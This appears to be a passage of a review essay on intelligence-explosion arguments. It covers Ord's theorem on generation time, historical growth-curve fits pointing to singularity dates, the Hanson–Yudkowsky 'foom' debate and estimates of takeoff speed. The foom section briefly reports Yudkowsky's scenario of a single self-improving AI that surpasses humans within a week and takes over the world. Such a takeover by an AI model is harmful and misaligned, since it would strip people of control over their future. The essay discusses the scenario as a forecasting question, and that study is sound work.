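Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get around the bottleneck, partly because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's second specification doesn't allow for this gain. The same algorithms also improve the largest models, so a near-frontier experiment still takes up as large a share of the budget. Small experiments would help only if they could stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties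 of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this raises the number of useful experiments once but doesn't change the condition for a runaway. To change that condition, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

### Growth between exponential and singular

Ord finds two faults in the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r. One is that it can't describe growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a mathematical singularity, because any r above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Other equations can, such as dA/dt = A log(A). Its percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. A grows as a double exponential, but its doubling times shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. If the equation is dA/dt = A log(A)²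 instead, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and a singularity follows because their sum is finite.

Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = A log(A). According to Ord, Kurzweil argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that this equation was more plausible than one with an exponent above 1, and that the long-run data already showed the growth it describes. Although he is the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, he rejected a mathematical singularity, in which A becomes infinite in finite time, because "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

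The equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of others, because they learn a little from one another. But even slightly diminishing returns would move growth out of this narrow zone. If every improvement took effect immediately, Kurzweil's preferred curve would be a special case.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

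Ord also objects that improvements do not take effect at once. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He compares the process to the feedback howl between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI research they can last months or years.

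Self-improvement that happens in cycles of fixed length cannot produce a mathematical singularity, even if the same growth formula would produce one in continuous time. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system instead gains A² at the end of each one-unit cycle, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite because each gain is finite and the system completes only a finite number of cycles by any given date. The same is true if any other finite formula replaces A².

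A singularity is possible only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it, since they add up to 2. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

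Capability must also eventually pass every finite level as the cycles continue, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. This is much easier to meet, since it is enough to add the same amount in every cycle, or even to add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if infinitely many improvement cycles fit before some finite date and their gains have an infinite sum. If only finitely many cycles fit before each date, capability is finite at each date, however large the gains. If infinitely many cycles fit but their gains have a finite sum, capability never passes that sum. If both conditions hold, all the cycles finish by a finite date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

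Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. If the nth cycle takes time 1/n, no singularity occurs, even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, a singularity occurs even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A.

Doubling time can't substitute for generation time. In the sequence above, the step from 1,806 to 3.3 million contains almost 11 doublings. If each cycle takes a year, the average doubling time during that step is under five weeks, and it falls towards zero in later steps. But each cycle still takes a year, so no singularity follows.

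Solomonoff's model passes Ord's test, at least in theory, because faster computers shorten the cycle. A scenario that Eth and Davidson consider, in which AI systems speed up their own training, also passes. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. To keep shortening the runs, developers would have to use some of each efficiency gain for faster training instead of a more capable model. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Davidson that the need to train new systems would make the transition to superhuman AI take one to three times as long, so they expect training to delay the transition but not prevent it.

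### What happens when cycles can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI research contains many feedback loops, from redesigning the software around a model, which can take seconds, to inventing a new way of making chips, which can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly unless the slower loops also advance. This is a more precise version of Thorstad's bottleneck objection, and it is a strong argument against a true singularity but a weaker one against very rapid growth.

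With a floor on generation time, what follows depends on how much each cycle adds. A fixed amount per cycle gives a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives an exponential. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth remains faster than exponential. Ord considers the fixed percentage quite plausible, and in that case an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at the pace of human work.
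2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the cycles, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An intelligence explosion might continue to the limit of what any intelligence could do, but the type of chip, the design of the software or a lack of training data could also stop it well short of that.

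The second and third phases could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress. Hardly anyone expected the infinity that Ord's theorem rules out, but the theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the quantity that determines when the acceleration ends.

Past growth alone can't show whether a singularity will occur. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, such acceleration implies a singularity, but growth could also keep accelerating this way forever along the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. An estimate of r from a few years of data has the same weakness, because the outcome depends on the whole future curve.

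The choice of measure matters less than the earlier dispute between Thorstad and Chalmers might suggest. Switching from A to its logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date. The exception is a measure that can become infinite while other abilities stay limited. For example, a system's average time between errors becomes infinite when its reliability on a set of tasks reaches 100%, but the system might still be unable to learn a new skill.

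Ord therefore recommends measuring the cycles directly. He suggests regulators could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

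## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

Some researchers have predicted a singularity by fitting curves to human history, without asking how an intelligent machine would work. They use population, economic output or lists of turning points, and find that the curves reach infinity at a finite date. Several of those dates fall in the first half of this century, which makes them look like independent support for Kurzweil's 2045. The most famous date, 13 November 2026, passed without a singularity.

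### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, announced that date in *Science* in November 1960 with his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

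The formula's typical error was about 7%. It becomes infinite late in 2026, with a stated uncertainty of five and a half years. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) says the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought crowding might speed up human population growth, because people can communicate and join forces against hunger and disease. Among fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding slows growth. In their fit to the human population, the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, so the exponent in the standard growth equation is about 2. Each doubling takes roughly half of the time left before doomsday, so the first doubling after 1960 takes 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8.

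For 1960, 66.87^0.99 is 64.1, which gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020, 6.87^0.99 is 6.74, which gives 27 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For three decades the formula underestimated world population. In the 1970s and 1980s it was still more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's figure overtook the real population around 1993 or 1994.

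The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. It peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s or around 1970, while the formula required it to keep rising, to 14% a year by 2020. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age, so at that rate each of them would have had to give birth roughly every 20 months.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the failure in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an Austrian retrospective. Population had accelerated mainly because fewer children died. Once child mortality was low, it had little further to fall, and surveys found that people almost everywhere wanted about two children. Von Foerster had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that worked like a thermostat, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families. Ediev argues that people turned out to have such a control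 built in. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite and wanted to draw attention to its growth.

The Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes a retrospective in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who considers the mathematics sound but thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. To show that the same mistake is possible with population decline, he applies Japan's current rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, to the whole world and finds that the last human would die on 5 May 3108.

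Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. If population follows a hyperbola, 1 divided by population falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the date of the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, population grew much more slowly, on a different curve, so von Foerster's formula never described all of the last two thousand years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

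After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko fits a new curve to the bend. The curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. This forecast looks hardly more reliable than von Foerster's. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report, already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, above the forecast peak, although Yakovenko used a data series that runs slightly lower. The decline he forecasts would also average 1.1% a year worldwide, faster than Japan's natural decrease today.

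### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a firmer explanation for the acceleration in a 1993 paper, "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". A population twice as large should produce about twice as many useful ideas, and any number of people can use each one. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer. These assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises with its size, and Kremer found that it had done so for most of the period.

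He also had a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off several populations from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them after 1500. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, as the model predicts. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, the inhabitants had died out. There are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, but this evidence supports the mechanism more directly than another fitted curve would.

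Kremer's work does not imply a date for a singularity. In his model, which does not include AI, people eventually become rich enough to have fewer children, which weakens the feedback from ideas to population.

### One curve or several?

Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, described the same acceleration without a hyperbola in "Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000). He fitted a few exponential curves, each dominant for a time, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

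Farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. If a new mode brought a jump of similar size, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Because each past mode had increased output by a factor of a few hundred before the next one began, Hanson "weakly" inferred that another might arrive within a century. His curve never becomes infinite. The data don't show what would cause the next jump, but in later work he proposed brain emulations, which could do most jobs and which companies could copy as fast as they could build hardware.

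Two previous jumps are very little to extrapolate from. But Hanson's account fits the pre-industrial past better than a single hyperbola does, since Yakovenko also needed separate curves before and after 1700.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette preferred a single curve that ends at a finite date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they examined population and world output from the year 0 to 1998, along with share prices going back to 1790. They concluded that all of these pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change to a new regime then, but did not attribute it to AI. In their model, the singularity arises because population, capital and technology feed one another's growth, so the combination can explode even if none of them would alone.

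The date is less secure than the margin of ten years suggests. A plain power law fitted to population gives 2078. When Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that quicken as the singularity approaches, they found two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and the first fitted better. They then repeated that fit on eight versions of the data, and all but the version that stopped in 1970 gave dates close to 2052. For the Dow Jones share index they got 2053, but only after discarding most of the fits because the parameters fell outside ranges they considered reasonable.

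The Dow fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 near 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

Population growth was already slowing when Johansen and Sornette wrote. They argued that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity, as friction stops a spinning coin, so the slowdown since 1970 could mean that the transition had begun. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because they count both the faster growth before 1970 and the slower growth afterwards as evidence for it.

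The most careful of these fits is Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study of world output since 10,000 BC for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety and other causes. It allows for chance by adding random shocks to the growth equation and estimating their size from the data, so the model gives probabilities for a range of possible futures. A reader's comment under the study summarises the result as a 50% chance of an "infinite explosion" before 2047. A follow-up post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, describes the result less dramatically, as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At that rate, output would double in under three years.

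Roodman was cautious about treating the explosion as a forecast. In a later paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he contrasts the historical pattern with a "reasonable inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and more countries are approaching the technological frontier. AI did not cause the acceleration in his data, but it is one way the acceleration could resume.

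These studies share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanson had used the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, and he gave the same series to Johansen and Sornette. Nobody measured output or counted the world's people in the distant past. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that statistical models generated the population figures for past centuries, so some of the regularity could come from those models.

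### Turning points since the origin of life

A third group of researchers measures the time between major events. They work in "big history", a field that treats the universe, life and human society as one story. Graeme Snooks, an Australian economic historian, argued in *The Dynamic Society* (1996) that each great transformation of life and society took about a third as long as the one before. In 2005, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov found a similar pattern in about 20 turning points from the origin of life to the present, with each interval about 2.67 times shorter than the last.

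Any such series meets Ord's Zeno condition, so it ends at a finite date. If the first interval lasts 100 years, the next three last about 37, 14 and 5, and the infinitely many intervals after the first fit into 60 years. Panov calculated the end date as 2004, give or take 15 years, so even the latest date in his range, 2019, has passed. He saw each turning point as the way out of an evolutionary crisis and did not consider AI the driving force.

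In 2018 the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev reanalysed Panov's list and another that Kurzweil had used. He fitted a hyperbola to the rate of turning points in each and got singularities in 2027 and 2029. He read these dates as the time when a long acceleration would turn into a slowdown, not when change would become infinite. He therefore agrees closely with Kurzweil about the curve but not about what comes next.

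| Work | Data | Implied date | Is AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population, AD 0–1958 | 2026 | No, cooperation among people |
| Kremer, 1993 | World population since one million BC | None | No, more people have more ideas |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output over two million years | A faster mode, perhaps within a century | Not in the data, though he later proposed brain emulations |
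| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 | No, population, capital and technology together |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (even odds) | Not in the data, but a possible route |
| Panov, 2005 | About 20 turning points | 2004 ± 15 | No, evolutionary crises |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Two lists of turning points | 2027 and 2029, as the start of a slowdown | No, a general pattern of evolution |

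The main objection to Kurzweil's best-known chart is that someone has to choose which turning points to count. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

Critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers argued that people who draw up such lists remember more of the recent past. This bias alone can produce the line. Suppose an editor whose interest fades the further back they look lists events from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago and so on. The gap after each event is then exactly half its age, so the points fall on a perfect line. An editor who did the same in the year 1500 would get the same line, ending in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued that a chart of this kind would make a singularity look near whenever someone drew it. The choice of axes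 also contributes to the pattern, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since it happened, which rules out half of the chart.

Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting 15 separate lists, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on which events were important and when they happened, but all of them showed acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not the charge of recency bias, because all 15 compilers looked back from the same few decades. A better defence of his 2045 date is that he derived it from the growth of computing, where he has machines and prices to measure.

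Kurzweil took the lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had assembled them for a 2002 paper and drew the opposite conclusion. Modis found that an S-curve described the growth of complexity about as well as an exponential did, and that on the S-curve the rate of change had peaked around 1990. The exponential predicted the next milestone around 2008 and another a few years later, while the S-curve predicts the next one in the 2030s. Modis has since argued that the milestones predicted by the exponential have not appeared. This test is as subjective as the chart, because a supporter of Kurzweil could nominate deep learning or ChatGPT, and the method gives no way to decide whether either ranks with the industrial revolution.

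### Evidence of a slowdown

In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, found that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. He took about 7,200 important events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. On his curve, the rate would fall to the level of the Middle Ages by 2024.

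World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could fall even while the number per year rose. Huebner's result is therefore evidence that each person contributes less, which agrees with Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that technology as a whole is slowing. Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary, a criticism others had already made of Kurzweil's own list.

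The American economist Robert Gordon used productivity statistics, which don't require anyone to rank inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he found that output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Its doubling time lengthened from about 25 years to 43, whereas it should shorten in an economy approaching a singularity. Gordon argued that electricity, running water and the combustion engine had transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once, and that computers had mostly changed communication and entertainment. His figures are strong evidence against the claim that output was already accelerating towards a singularity, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a future technology that could itself do research.

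William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, designed tests for that possibility in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs such as labour. As in Whitfill and Wu's model of AI research, the threshold is 1. Above it, cheap computing gradually takes over production and growth accelerates without limit. Well before a singularity, productivity growth should therefore speed up, capital's share of national income should climb towards 100%, and spending should shift towards information goods even as they get cheaper.

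Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as had the share of information technology within capital, but Nordhaus estimated that on those trends the economy would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity. He concluded that a singularity was not near. The tests are a better guide than a fitted date because they follow from a mechanism and each can fail separately. But his data end before companies began spending heavily on generative AI, and an explosion confined to AI research could progress far before it appeared in national accounts.

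### What a curve can establish without a cause

Fitting a curve to population data can rule out some claims about the past, such as the claim that population has grown at a steady exponential rate since prehistory. Yakovenko calculates that if growth had continued at the rate of the first few thousand years in his data, there would be about 0.2 billion people today, a fortieth of the real number. Any theory of history therefore has to explain why growth accelerated.

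The same data can't fix a date, because very different curves fit almost equally well. In *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, readers can move doomsday to about 2100 and raise the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 and still get a reasonably good fit. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that other researchers have obtained exponents from 0.7 to 1. A forecaster in 1960 also couldn't have learned from the population totals that the curve was about to fail. To foresee that, they had to look at births and child mortality, the causes behind the totals.

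Output accelerated for ten thousand years, but income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one theory explains both. In this theory, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when birth rates fell and richer families stopped having more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, a blog post on von Foerster's equation, describes 1960 as the year the singularity was "cancelled" and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers.

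If that is right, von Foerster's forecast failed because of a change in human fertility, which is not evidence against an AI-driven explosion. The long record supports such an explosion only if AI can take over the role that population growth used to play. Companies can buy more AI labour as their income rises, which parents could never do with children. But the historical data contain no period in which machines did the research, so we can't tell from them whether AI labour would be good enough to replace human researchers, or whether the need for experiments and computing power would hold it back.

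## Would it come from one system, many systems or enhanced humans, and how suddenly?

An intelligence explosion needs something that gets better at improving itself. This could be a single program, a large population of programs, people closely linked to computers, or a whole economy. The speed of the explosion depends partly on which of these it is, because software takes minutes to copy, a chip factory takes years to build, and a child takes two decades to grow up.

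### Vinge's four routes

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks, human–computer interfaces and biological enhancement. AI now gets most of the attention, but Vinge also made concrete proposals for networks and interfaces. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. Of all his proposals, he expected the internet to progress fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else.

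He was more cautious about wiring computers into brains. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, he thought. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a link while keeping the brain's existing connections would be much harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the electrodes already in place.

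Three of the four routes still have prominent defenders. Most recent work on intelligence explosions is about AI, Kurzweil still expects people to merge with machines through brain interfaces, and a 2026 paper by three researchers at Google revives the network route. The case for a runaway is weakest for biological enhancement. If it works by altering or selecting embryos, each cycle takes a human generation, and according to Ord's analysis, the length of each cycle limits how long growth can keep accelerating.

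### One program or a shared economy?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about whether one AI could outrun the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. As Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view, a few deep insights would produce an AI with a much better architecture. It would improve slowly and unnoticed at first, then go from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week, after which it could take over the world.

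Yudkowsky's main argument was that history has no precedent for an AI that could rewrite its own code, because such an AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Natural selection produced cats and dinosaurs, but they hardly changed how natural selection works. Humans produced science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compared the AI's progress to a wheelbarrow whose speed rises in proportion to the distance it has covered, so that its distance grows exponentially instead of linearly. He therefore rejected forecasts that assume past trends in economic growth would continue after such an AI arrived. If the next big invention were instead a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years, because the brain's basic design would stay the same.

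He also answered the objection that each gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, he argued, and each step up in intelligence had not taken exponentially longer. This shows that returns did not collapse on the way up to human intelligence, but it is little evidence of what the returns would be beyond that point.

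Hanson replied with a real example of using tools to improve tools. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer scientist, proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever had so large a lead in such a useful technology, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

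Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because too little of his team's output improved its ability to produce more. Human brains, by contrast, did take over the world. Hanson explained this differently in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage, which gives 15 arguments against a sudden takeover by one AI, a scenario that Hanson wrote "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". One argument is that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have required only a small change in the brain. Another is that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance.

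Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, and less with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found that at most two of the five main events in the early fossil record fitted this ranking. Farming had sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and writing could hardly have caused the farming speed-up, since few people could write. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to predict growth rates, and that a better design doesn't always lead to a larger population. A wolf that hunts better but needs more food may leave fewer wolves, because there are only so many rabbits. That is a reasonable answer, but Hanson had a stronger response. He asked why we should expect the next such change to speed up growth if earlier ones had not caused the speed-ups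 of the past.

They disagreed most about speed, which largely determines how many actors would matter. If the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times. Hanson did not believe capability could double in as little as an hour, which would leave rivals no time to react. He also expected leaked information and shared standards to keep competitors close together, as they had in farming and industry.

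Later AI partly supports both of them. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because he thought AI mainly lacked knowledge. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. Today's language models owe much of their ability to vast human knowledge, which supports Hanson, but they learned it from text instead of receiving it as hand-written rules, which supports Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc. The companies that build them employ thousands of researchers, unlike the small team in Yudkowsky's scenario. But his claim was about what happens once an AI can redesign itself, so the way people built earlier systems can't refute it.

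### Growth from copied brains

Hanson also expects extremely fast growth, but from whole-brain emulation. In *The Age of Em*, engineers scan particular human brains in enough detail to run working copies on computers. An emulation thinks as the original person did and can do the same job. Companies make many copies of the most productive emulations, and the economy doubles roughly every month.

Growth speeds up because workers stop being scarce. In a standard economic model where capital, such as machines and buildings, earns a third of all income, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Doubling both doubles output. At present the number of workers can't double in less than a few decades, but an emulation can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on. The economy can then double as quickly as factories can double the whole stock of computers,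 machines and factories, so if that takes a month, the economy can double in a month.

This scenario doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent. The millionth copy can be as clever as the first, and no program needs to understand or rewrite its own code. Growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic unless new ideas speed it up further. Many owners share in that growth because they trade with one another and none can do everything alone.

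The weak point was Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive before human-level AI built by other means. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, called this assumption very shaky in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He expected AI to take off once people saw that it worked, as aviation had after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. Money and talent would produce better results, which would attract more money. Hall's sequence looks much closer to what has happened since, because investment in AI has soared and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

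Hanson's growth argument still holds, because it applies to any worker that a company can copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. They estimate that if AI matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would then write better software, letting the same computers run even more of them. The first step resembles Hanson's copied workers and the second is Yudkowsky's feedback, so the two mechanisms are compatible.

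### What "slow" and "fast" takeoff mean

According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A "hard" takeoff is similar to a fast one. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, uses "hard takeoff" to mean a dramatic leap in capability soon after the feedback begins.

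The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Even at the start, Christiano's slow takeoff is about six times as fast as present growth, and Bostrom could well have classed it as moderate.

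In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says he expects a slow takeoff. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. In his view, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, so the most powerful ones will start from a much larger economy. People who expect a fast takeoff think the weaker systems will matter far less.

His test measures output, which can jump even when technology improves smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows at a constant exponential rate, while the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff is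 slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, world output rises by only about two-thirds in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, prefers not to call even gradual takeoffs slow. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his earlier model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. AI that is clearly superhuman would follow within another year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports his March 2025 estimate that these feedback loops would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten years of progress.

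Chan and colleagues find that progress could be even faster if returns to research stay high. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns ratio, the measure that Eth and Davidson used. At those values, with all AI research automated and no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. They stress that the data are limited and that experiments or three-month training runs could slow this acceleration. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote this paper, so it is not fully independent support for their earlier work.

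### Software, chips and factories

Most of these estimates assume that AI improves only its own software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add two slower feedback loops. AI could also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories. They expect AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and the companies have all the data on their own work. Chip design would come next, and then the factories, which involve mining, construction and skilled physical work.

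The table gives their estimates for three intelligence explosions, each of which adds one feedback loop to the previous one. The estimates measure progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
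| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^13-fold |
| AI technology | Software and chip designs | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
| Full stack | Software, chip designs and the number of chips | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold, or 10^14-fold using all the sun's energy |

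The chances rise down the table because the added loops have stronger returns. In the past, each doubling of research on hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For the last loop, Davidson and colleagues argue, much as Hanson did about emulations, that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate unless raw materials become too hard to extract. All three percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

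The limits in the last column are much less certain. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about one jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, software could provide about four more such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five. But nobody knows whether the relationship will hold so far beyond any existing system.

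This division also weakens one of the main objections to an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implied that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop a software explosion. Even if that estimate is right, progress could still accelerate later, once AI supplies the missing computing power by improving chips and building more of them. This would take much longer, since each cycle would at first depend on factories that take years to build. But a large software explosion could come first and help engineers shorten those delays.

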